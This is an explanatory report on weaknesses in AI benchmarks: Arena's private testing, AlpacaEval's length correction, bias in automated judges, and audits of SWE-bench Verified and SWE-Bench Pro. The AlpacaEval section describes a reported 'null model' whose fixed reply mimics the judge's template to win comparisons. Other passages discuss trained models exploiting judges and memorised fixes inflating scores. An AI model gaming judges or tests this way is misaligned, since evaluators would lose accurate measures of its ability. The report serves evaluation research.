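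*Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical critique of the simulation, argues that these differences are "not a problem" because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Suppose 27 variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes. On average, the winner's measured rating will be about 42 points above the average variant's true rating. About 38 of those points reflect a real preference that new voters would share, and only about 4 are luck.

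This answers the complaint about noise but not the one about construct validity. If the variants differ mainly in charm, the developer has found the most charming one, and more votes will confirm the choice. The ranking is also unfair to a developer with only one entry. Its models may be better on average than a rival's and still finish lower, because the rival could test dozens of variants and publish the best.

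### The live experiments

Cohere's researchers also tested the effect on the Arena. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that the copies were the same. One got a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the result was ordinary noise and that the margins of error, around 20 points either way, overlapped.

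The operators are right that noise can explain the 17-point gap, since the standard error of the difference was about 15 points. But a developer who publishes the higher result benefits from that noise. With margins this wide, choosing the better of two identical copies would gain about 6 points on average. The experiment is consistent with the table above and does not support a gain of 100 points.

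The researchers then submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. Their ratings were 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference in what voters liked. But the argument about the simulation depends on how far apart a typical developer's variants are, and one pair of models can't show that.

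### Repeated questions and the 112% figure

Private testing also gives developers data. In each battle, the site sends the visitor's prompt to both models, and a developer that runs its own model can keep every prompt it receives. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had received 29.7% combined. Part of the difference came from how often the site chose each model. On their busiest days in the sample, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in about 34% of battles, while Reka's highest share was 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that many of these models come from large companies.

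Old prompts are useful to developers because visitors often ask the same things again. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received from the Arena between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% of prompts in an average month were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. In Angulo and colleagues' terms, letting visitors write the questions prevents most direct contamination but leaves distributional contamination, since a developer can train on the kinds of question that visitors tend to ask.

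To estimate how much such training helps, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model. Arena data made up 0%, 30% and 70% of their training mixes. The team compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. An automated judge, GPT-4o, picked the better answer to each prompt.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
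|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose by 26.4 percentage points in this experiment, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The widely repeated figure of 112% is that increase relative to the starting win rate. It is not a rise in an Arena rating, and no humans voted. An early abstract of the paper described the gain as "on the arena distribution", which is easy to misread, but the conference abstract names ArenaHard.

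A gain on ArenaHard may still carry over to human votes. Model rankings on ArenaHard have a correlation of 98.6% with those on the Arena, so the automated judge usually ranks models in the same order as visitors do. However, that agreement across many models doesn't establish that the two methods would agree about a model trained specifically on Arena data. Such a model might have learned to give answers that the judge scores highly, as well as answers that people prefer.

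The team used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, as a second method. Scores on it did not improve, and the team took this as a sign that Arena data helps with little besides the Arena. The flat scores do show that the models had not become more knowledgeable. But practice at conversation would not normally teach a model more law or chemistry, so the scores don't show whether the models had become better at conversation in general or had only learned what Arena users prefer. Conversations with a different group of users would have been a better check.

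### Retired models and rigged votes

The mix of prompts on the Arena changes over time, even though many prompts recur. Russian prompts, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that no longer takes part keeps a rating based on the old mix, and that rating may understate how well it would do on the new one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a simulation of this problem with four models and two types of task. One model was weak on the first type and strong on the second. When it stayed in the pool while the second type became more common, its rating recovered. When the researchers retired it halfway through, its final rating was too low, and the other models' ratings also shifted because they depended on its old results.

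In spring 2025, 205 of the Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the site listed only 47 as retired. Open-weight models were more likely than commercial ones to be among the 205. The simulation shows that retiring models can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much this distorted the Arena's actual ranking.

Dishonest voters can also distort the rankings. Several research groups have published evidence that people can sometimes work out which model wrote an anonymous answer, and that a modest number of coordinated votes can then move a model up or down the rankings. The Arena limits votes from each internet address, uses tests to block bots and looks for suspicious voting patterns. Selective disclosure of private variants can raise scores even if every visitor votes honestly.

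### The operators' changes and the Arena in late 2026

LMArena denied that it had secretly favoured large companies. It replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself. But it also promised to list retired models clearly and, when a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, to mark the released model's rating as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes.

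The company shortened its name to Arena in 2026, and its current rules go further. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the rating of any model that a developer has tested anonymously stays preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. A developer who wants a model ranked shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it, a rule that would have cost the experimental Maverick its place.

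New votes can greatly reduce the effect of luck on a score. Suppose the winner of 27 equally good variants starts with 3,000 votes and a score that is 13 points too high by chance. If Arena pools old and new votes, another 3,000 votes will roughly halve the excess, and by 27,000 votes in total it will fall to between 1 and 2 points. Discarding the old votes would remove the excess at once. New votes can't correct for a preference for charming answers, because the new voters have the same tastes as the old ones.

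Arena did not adopt the two recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that would have ended selective disclosure: a strict limit on the number of private variants and permanent publication of every variant's score. Developers may still test several variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Arena also shares conversations from these tests to help developers improve their models, so private testing still gives them an advantage in data.

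Arena now also sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and by June 2026 this service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Some of the companies in its ranking are therefore potential customers, which gives outsiders more reason to want the private results published. Arena releases its ranking software and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check part of the calculation.

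By late 2026, the scores at the top of the ranking had become very close. In the 23 November edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, third place had 1513 and tenth place had 1501. By the Bradley–Terry formula, voters would prefer the leader to the tenth-placed model only about 54% of the time. After 3,000 votes each, the best of 27 variants would be expected to gain 13 points by luck, enough to lift a model from tenth place to third.

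Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 entered that week with a rating of 1503, level with the company's older Claude Opus 4.6. Visitors may be asking questions that both models answer well, or they may like the older model's style enough to make up for weaker answers. The overall rating doesn't show which explanation is right. IT之家 notes in its weekly report that the ratings reflect users' subjective preferences and do not test absolute ability.

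## AlpacaEval: a fixed reply that wins over automated judges

A new model on Chatbot Arena may need weeks or months to collect enough votes. Developers who compare many versions of a model can't wait that long, so in 2023 several research groups began using automated judges instead of human voters (e.g. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023).

AlpacaEval, a benchmark from Stanford University, has 805 fixed instructions of the kind people type into a chatbot. The model under test replies to each one, and a judge compares its reply with one from a baseline model. In version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. The judge receives the two replies in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's reply is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, so the baseline scores 50%.

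An AlpacaEval run costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes, according to its documentation. The documentation lists an earlier GPT-4 judge at $13.60 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with $300 for crowdworkers. The developers also had four people compare replies to each of about 650 instructions. The judge agreed with the majority 69.2% of the time, while one person agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time, partly because the judge was more consistent. But a rule that always picks the longer reply agreed with the majority 62.2% of the time, so a judge can come close to human agreement by considering only length. The developers warn against relying on AlpacaEval for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model.

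### Correcting for length

Developers soon found that longer replies won more often. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both models' replies had the same length. As in the Arena's style control, they included length in a formula fitted to the verdicts:

P(model wins) = logistic(quality + length effect),

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and the quality term also allows for how hard each instruction is. The length effect is

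c × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences).

The tanh function levels off, so an extremely long reply gains little more from its length than a long one does. After estimating the terms for a model, the software sets the length effect to zero and averages the predictions again.

Suppose a model has a quality term of −0.4 and a coefficient c of 0.8, and its reply is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length effect is 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is 55%, compared with 40% without the length effect.

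Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows the resulting win rates in percent.

| Model | Original, concise | Original, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
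| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |

The correction worked well for the first two models. For the other two, the gap between concise and detailed replies shrank by only 2 or 3 points, although it became smaller relative to their scores. As on the Arena, some of the advantage of longer replies may be deserved. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that developers could still move one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by asking it for replies of different lengths.

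Correcting for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, which made AlpacaEval look like a cheap substitute for the Arena. The largest falls in rank were among open-weight models trained on human preferences, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward longer replies.

### The same reply to every question

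Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested how high a program with no ability could score. Their "null model" ignores the question and always returns the same text. No human reader would prefer its output to a real answer. The table compares its scores with the best verified scores of real models in October 2024.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model |
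|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, original win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| ArenaHard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The null model won less than 1% of comparisons when its fixed text only praised itself or told the judge to choose it. The successful text imitated the layout of the template that presents the two replies to the judge, so the judge misidentified which text it was meant to compare. A handwritten version had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. Zheng and colleagues then improved this version by adding an opening, trying random changes to it and keeping those that the judge favoured.

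They did this without using the benchmarks' own questions, so a private test set would have given no protection. The trick exploits the judge and works whatever the question is. Dubois and colleagues had added length control to stop models from gaming the benchmark with long replies. But because it compensates for short replies like the null model's, it raised the null model's win rate by almost 10 points.

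AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 with the Arena was measured on chatbots that were all designed to answer the question. As with ArenaHard, a high correlation therefore guarantees little about a model built to score well with the judge. The null model's score is the kind of very large error that El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem concerns.

The judge in these experiments was a GPT-4 model from 2023, so the scores don't show that judges in 2026 would accept the same text. Anyone who read a few of the replies would have caught the cheating, but Zheng and colleagues point out that someone determined to cheat could use a language model to write something less obvious.

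### Biases in current judges

Judges can also give misleading verdicts when nobody is trying to fool them. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured this on five language-model judges from 2026 and two from 2024. Each test uses a pair of answers, one known to be better. The researchers change a detail that should not matter, such as the order of the answers, and measure the share of verdicts that change. They then subtract the share that changes when they send the same prompt twice.

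Position bias has almost disappeared by this measure. Swapping the two answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the older ones. An evaluator can remove the remaining bias by showing the judge the answers in both orders and averaging the results.

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five newer judges penalized them, often rejecting the better answer when the researchers had padded it. A correction that assumes judges favor long answers could therefore make the newer judges' scores less accurate.

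Tone and citations influence the new judges as much as the old ones. On maths and science questions, padding and emotional rewriting together reduced the five judges' average accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%. These results may overstate the bias. Both original answers in each pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity, so an emotional rewrite may have made the better answer worse. The judges also chose answers less often when they contained invented citations, which could be good judgement.

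Judges that read images as well as text are less consistent. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that their sensitivity to order varied widely and that they were even more sensitive to length. Cheaper judges can also bring back position bias. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict without an explanation. These cost about one thirty-seventh as much as a typical 2026 judge, but all eight had this bias, which changed up to 24 verdicts in 100.

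A judge's preference for its own output is harder to measure. MM-JudgeBias found that judges tended to score their own answers higher than other models' answers. But a judge may prefer its own text simply because that text is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains. To distinguish bias from a real difference in quality, evaluators need an independent measure of quality, such as expert verdicts on the same outputs.

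*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that these biases matter more when developers use a judge as a reward model, because the trained model may learn to exploit them. Developers could then unintentionally train a model that games the judge as the null model does, though to a milder degree.

### Panels of judges

Evaluators might hope to cancel out one judge's quirks by taking a majority vote among several. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main experiment, the judges classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

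The value of extra judges depends on whether they make mistakes on the same items. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r,

effective number of independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Nine judges count as anywhere from nine votes, if they are uncorrelated, to one, if they are perfectly correlated. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, five judges would provide about 2.0 votes, and no number of judges could provide more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

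The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, whereas Kohli's simulation predicted about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. When all nine judges gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

| Task | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
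| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 92.7% | 95.5% | 2.0 |

The last row is closest to AlpacaEval's task. Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest error correlation of any pair, at 0.60, and a panel with only the best judge from each developer had just 1.9 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped.

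Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a few of the shared "mistakes" may be reasonable readings. Ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

The comparison with the best judge is also a little unfair to panels, since an evaluator needs correct answers to find out which judge is best. On the first task, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly picked judge would be on average. Panels therefore help against the quirks of individual judges but offer little protection against errors that most judges share. Newer models seem to share many such errors. Lukassen and colleagues found that misleading cues tended to change the verdicts of typed decision models and ordinary judges on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two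 groups.

### Adding a few human verdicts

Human verdicts can reveal a judge's average error and also help correct it. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and wrongly accepts 20% of bad ones. A model that is right 40% of the time will score 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48%, and a model that is right 90% of the time will score 83%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this general pattern, in which an imperfect judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones.

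The two models stay in the same order in this example because the judge makes the same kinds of error at the same rates on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that a correction may not work equally well for different models, which makes comparisons between models more fragile than single scores.

In the worst case, a judge reverses the ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for yes-or-no questions when every tested model correctly answers all the questions the judge does and some others. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 such questions correctly, while model A answers those 80 and 5 others correctly, and model B answers those 80 and 15 others correctly. The judge grades against its own answers, so it marks A wrong on 5 questions and B wrong on 15. It gives A 95% and B 85%, but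 their true scores are 85% and 95%.

To correct such errors, evaluators can have people grade a random sample of the outputs and compute

estimate = mean judge score on all items + mean of (human score − judge score) on the human-scored items.

For example, a judge grades 10,000 answers and accepts 78%. People grade a random 200 of these and accept 132, while the judge accepted 152 of the same 200. The people's acceptance rate is 10 percentage points lower, so the estimate is 68%. On average over many random samples, the estimate equals the share people would have accepted if they had graded all 10,000.

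It would have exposed the null model with very little work. If people had compared 20 of the model's replies with the baseline's, they would never have preferred the model's. The second term would then have cancelled the judge's high score, leaving an estimate near zero.

Small differences between good models are much more expensive to measure. When the judge has scored a very large number of items, the variance of the estimate is approximately

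variance of (human score − judge score) / number of human-scored items.

A judge that often disagrees with people makes this larger, and a poor enough judge would make the estimate worse than the human scores alone. Evaluators can prevent this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight in both terms. With the best weight, the variance becomes

(1 − ρ²) × variance of human scores / number of human-scored items,

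where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge scores. The judge therefore makes each human verdict worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) verdicts.

| Correlation between judge and people | Most that 200 human verdicts can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

A correlation of 0.7 thus saves about half of the human work, however many items the judge scores. In the example above, if the judge's errors on the 200 answers were 23 false passes and 3 false rejections, the correlation would be about 0.71. The standard error would be 3.3 points with the 200 human verdicts alone and about 2.4 with the judge's help. Suppose people graded a separate sample for each of two such models. For a 2-point gap between the models to be twice its standard error, an evaluator would need about 4,500 human verdicts per model without the judge and still about 2,200 with it.

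The correction also uses human verdicts as the ground truth. When two replies clearly differed in length, AlpacaEval's crowdworkers chose the longer one 64% of the time and the GPT-4 judge chose it 68% of the time. Correcting the judge to match the crowdworkers would therefore leave most of its preference for longer replies in place.

### When the judge is no better than the model

Evaluators most need help with the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that in this situation, a judge can at most halve the number of human verdicts needed for a given precision. Their theorem assumes that people and the judge both mark each output as good or bad, and that people grade a random sample. It also assumes that the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model's outputs are good. Under these conditions,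 ρ² is at most 0.5, and the limit holds for any unbiased estimate that uses only the two sets of scores, even with unlimited judge scores.

The reason is that a strong model makes few mistakes, and a weaker judge makes at least as many mistakes of its own. Suppose 90 of a model's 100 answers are good and the judge agrees with people on 90 of the 100. The value of its verdicts depends on which 10 it gets wrong:

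| The judge's 10 errors | Value of one human verdict with the judge's help |
|---|---|
| 10 false rejections | 1.80 |
| 5 false rejections and 5 false passes | 1.25 |
| 10 false passes | 1.00 |

In the last case, the judge accepts every answer, so its verdicts don't show which ones are bad. Yet its agreement rate is 90%, the same as in the other two cases. Agreement rates are the usual evidence that a judge is good enough to replace people, but they aren't sufficient on their own.

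In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the maximum saving stayed below a factor of two except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. On MMLU, the maximum saving was often far below two.

The limit does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the extended version of the theorem allows a factor of up to four. Better sampling, such as grouping similar questions, may also help, but in the paper's experiments it rarely achieved more than a factor of two for the strongest models.

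### GDPval: an automated grader checked against experts

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows how these limits apply to professional tasks. The team collected 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, including writing a legal memo and designing a production line, and published 220 of them. Experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. The team collected nine comparisons per published task for each model, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

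To offer something cheaper, the team built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It scored each comparison 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. The team defined agreement between two graders as

1 − |first score − second score|,

averaged over the comparisons. The grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with one another was 70.8%.

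The 5-point difference matters more than its size suggests, because random verdicts of 1 or 0 would produce 50% agreement. The grader was therefore 15.7 points above chance and the experts 20.8. If wins and losses are about equally common and ties are rare, 65.7% agreement corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.31. By the formula above, adding the grader's verdicts would make each expert verdict as informative as about 1.1 expert verdicts alone. The gain is small partly because the experts often disagreed with each other, so no grader could have predicted their individual verdicts very well.

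Agreement also varied by model, and was highest for weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. A grader that always chose the human's work would do well on these too. On OpenAI's most capable models, the grader agreed less with experts, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to models' tendency to favour their own responses. Since the grader is itself an OpenAI model, this is the error that would matter most to a customer comparing OpenAI's products with a competitor's.

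The team excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not assess them reliably. Some required internet access, some involved programming languages other than Python, and some involved sounds that the grader could not interpret. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert comparison and do not consider the grader a full substitute for it.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company now has a panel of several models compare outputs on the same 220 public tasks in pairs, then converts the results into ratings. A panel reduces dependence on any one developer's grader, but it does not reduce errors that the judges share.

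## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: human-checked coding tests that failed audit

A software test runs code and checks what it does, so length and tone don't affect the result as they can with human voters and automated judges. Coding benchmarks therefore usually grade with tests. The best known is SWE-bench, released in 2023. Scores on its human-checked version, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. Many developers later moved to SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks people had also checked. In 2026 OpenAI audited both and found that many of their tests reject correct solutions.

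### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's programmers have already resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the change. It must write a patch, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests that will grade it.

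The tests come from the project's own repair, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass after the original repair, so they check whether a patch resolves the issue. "Pass-to-pass" tests are regression tests that pass before and after the repair. A patch must pass every test in both groups.

Programmers wrote these tests to confirm one particular repair, so the tests can reject other correct ones. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue describes a function that ignores its "copy" setting. The hidden test requires a warning whose exact wording the programmers chose in a discussion the model can't see, so a model could repair the function sensibly and still fail.

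### The 2024 human filter

To remove such tasks, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three people rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had a vague issue and 61.1% had unfair tests. The filter also covered other faults and removed 68.3% of the tasks in total. OpenAI selected 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

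GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench. Verified had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the filter removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

Even a strict filter can leave many flawed tasks if most of the original ones are flawed. Suppose 1,200 of the 1,699 tasks were flawed and each of the three reviewers independently noticed 60% of the flawed ones. All three would miss 0.4³, or 6.4%, of them, which is about 77 tasks. If the reviewers kept all 499 sound tasks, 13% of the remaining set would be flawed. The share would be higher if reviewers tended to overlook the same flaws.

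### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only 6 points higher than six months before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported.

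| Flaw | What goes wrong | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | The tests require an implementation detail that the issue leaves open | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests | The tests check functions that the issue does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | Various faults in tests or descriptions | 5.1% | 7 |
| All flaws | | 59.4% | 82 |

The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. The task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in code that specify what kind of value a variable holds. The original programmers wrote a helper function for this called "get_annotation", and the test file imports it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the task's issue. If a model puts the same logic in a function with a different name, or in no separate function, its code produces working diagrams, but the test file stops with an import error before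 it checks any of them.

The task sympy-18199 has a wide test, which checks for more than the issue asks. The task concerns a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p), where only the remainder after division by p matters. The issue reports that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. In the original project, one set of changes resolved this issue and two others, including a request to support values of p that are not prime. The hidden tests cover all three, so models often corrected the missing solution but failed tests for the other issues.

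The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. The tests for those tasks accept some patches, but they could still reject other correct patches or accept incorrect ones. If no model could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The top score of 80.9% would then leave less than 3 points for measuring better programming.

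### Memorised fixes

GPT-5.2, however, solved 31 of the flawed tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests need a new parameter called "edit_only" that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then checked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the issue, the original fix and the tests, and 15 turns to draw out details that the other model could only have learned in training. One automated judge rated how much each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the answer itself, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

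Given only a task's identification number, Gemini wrote out details of the issue and the complete fix, including line numbers. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 produced a fix after seeing part of an issue's title. These examples are good evidence that all three models had trained on some of the tasks or their solutions. They don't show how much this raised the models' scores, because OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model had memorised.

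Having seen the original fix in training helps a model most when the tests require something that the issue leaves out. If the issue fully describes the desired behaviour, a skilled model can work out a fix, and remembering the original adds little. But even a skilled model can't work out that a helper function must be called "get_annotation" if the issue doesn't give the name. Suppose two equally skilled models each solve 397 of the 418 tasks in which OpenAI found no flaw. One remembers enough to pass 60 of the 82 flawed tasks, and the other passes 20. They will score 91.4% and 83.4%, an 8-point gap caused only by differences in what they saw in training.

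### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, with 731 of the tasks public. The tasks are larger than SWE-bench's, and the original fixes change 107 lines of code on average.

Scale AI had tried to prevent both problems that OpenAI later reported in SWE-bench Verified. People rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements based on the tests and, where necessary, named the functions and classes that the tests use. Models would have learned about "get_annotation" from such a note. People also removed irrelevant tests. To limit contamination, Scale AI kept 1,134 tasks private and took the public ones from projects with copyleft licences, whose conditions might discourage AI developers from training on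 the code. In February, OpenAI found less memorisation in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The two figures are not directly comparable, and much of the rise may be due to more generous test conditions. The benchmark's results page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists GPT-5 at 23.3% in its text but 41.8% in its table, apparently because Scale AI had since lifted a spending cap and raised the limit on an agent's turns from 50 to 250. The 80.3% is Claude Fable 5's score in Anthropic's own harness, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

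An automated filter checked the tasks and the models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents examined each task's code and ran its tests, after which a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The engineers' judgement overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the cases where the agents had assigned a task to a category of fault.

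OpenAI found overly strict tests and unstated requirements, which correspond to the narrow and wide tests of the earlier audit, as well as misleading instructions and low-coverage tests. One task's misleading instructions specified a single space where the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested work, so they pass incomplete fixes. OpenAI retracted its recommendation five months after making it and did not name a replacement.

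### Scores above the share of sound tasks

If 34.1% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, only 65.9% are sound. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3%, but this does not prove that it cheated, because a model can still pass some broken tasks.

A score of 80.3% means that the model passed 587 tasks. The engineers considered 482 tasks sound, and in about 69 others they most often chose low coverage as the main fault. Even if the model passed all of these, at least 36 of its passes came from tasks that the engineers considered broken mainly for other reasons. The agents' figures give a minimum of 26. The model may have guessed the missing details, inferred them from the surrounding code, remembered them or looked up the fix during the run. The reviewers may also have been too harsh on some tasks. The score doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

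Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified by June 2026. That is 475 of 500 tasks, so the model passed at least 57 that OpenAI's engineers had found flawed. The score is still informative about the other 418 tasks, because even if the model passed all 82 flawed ones, it also passed at least 393 of the rest, or 94%.

A score below the share of sound tasks can also be inaccurate, because a model can fail many sound tasks and make up for it with incomplete fixes that low-coverage tests accept.

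### Errors in both directions

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that o3 often failed, so it was well suited to finding false rejections but not false passes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for false passes by strengthening the tests. They wrote new tests for code that the old ones did not reach, then created plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

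Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for false rejections by loosening tests. Two language models from different companies read each task's issue and tests, and judged whether every reasonable fix would pass. The researchers flagged a task when both models predicted that some correct fixes would fail, which happened for 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. On tasks with known answers, the pair caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

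Claude Opus 5.5 alone had the same two rates on these tasks as the two judges combined. GPT-6.1 Sol alone caught 94% but wrongly flagged 18% of the sound tasks. Requiring the judges to agree protected the result from GPT-6.1 Sol's false alarms, but an evaluator who had known to use only Claude would have done equally well.

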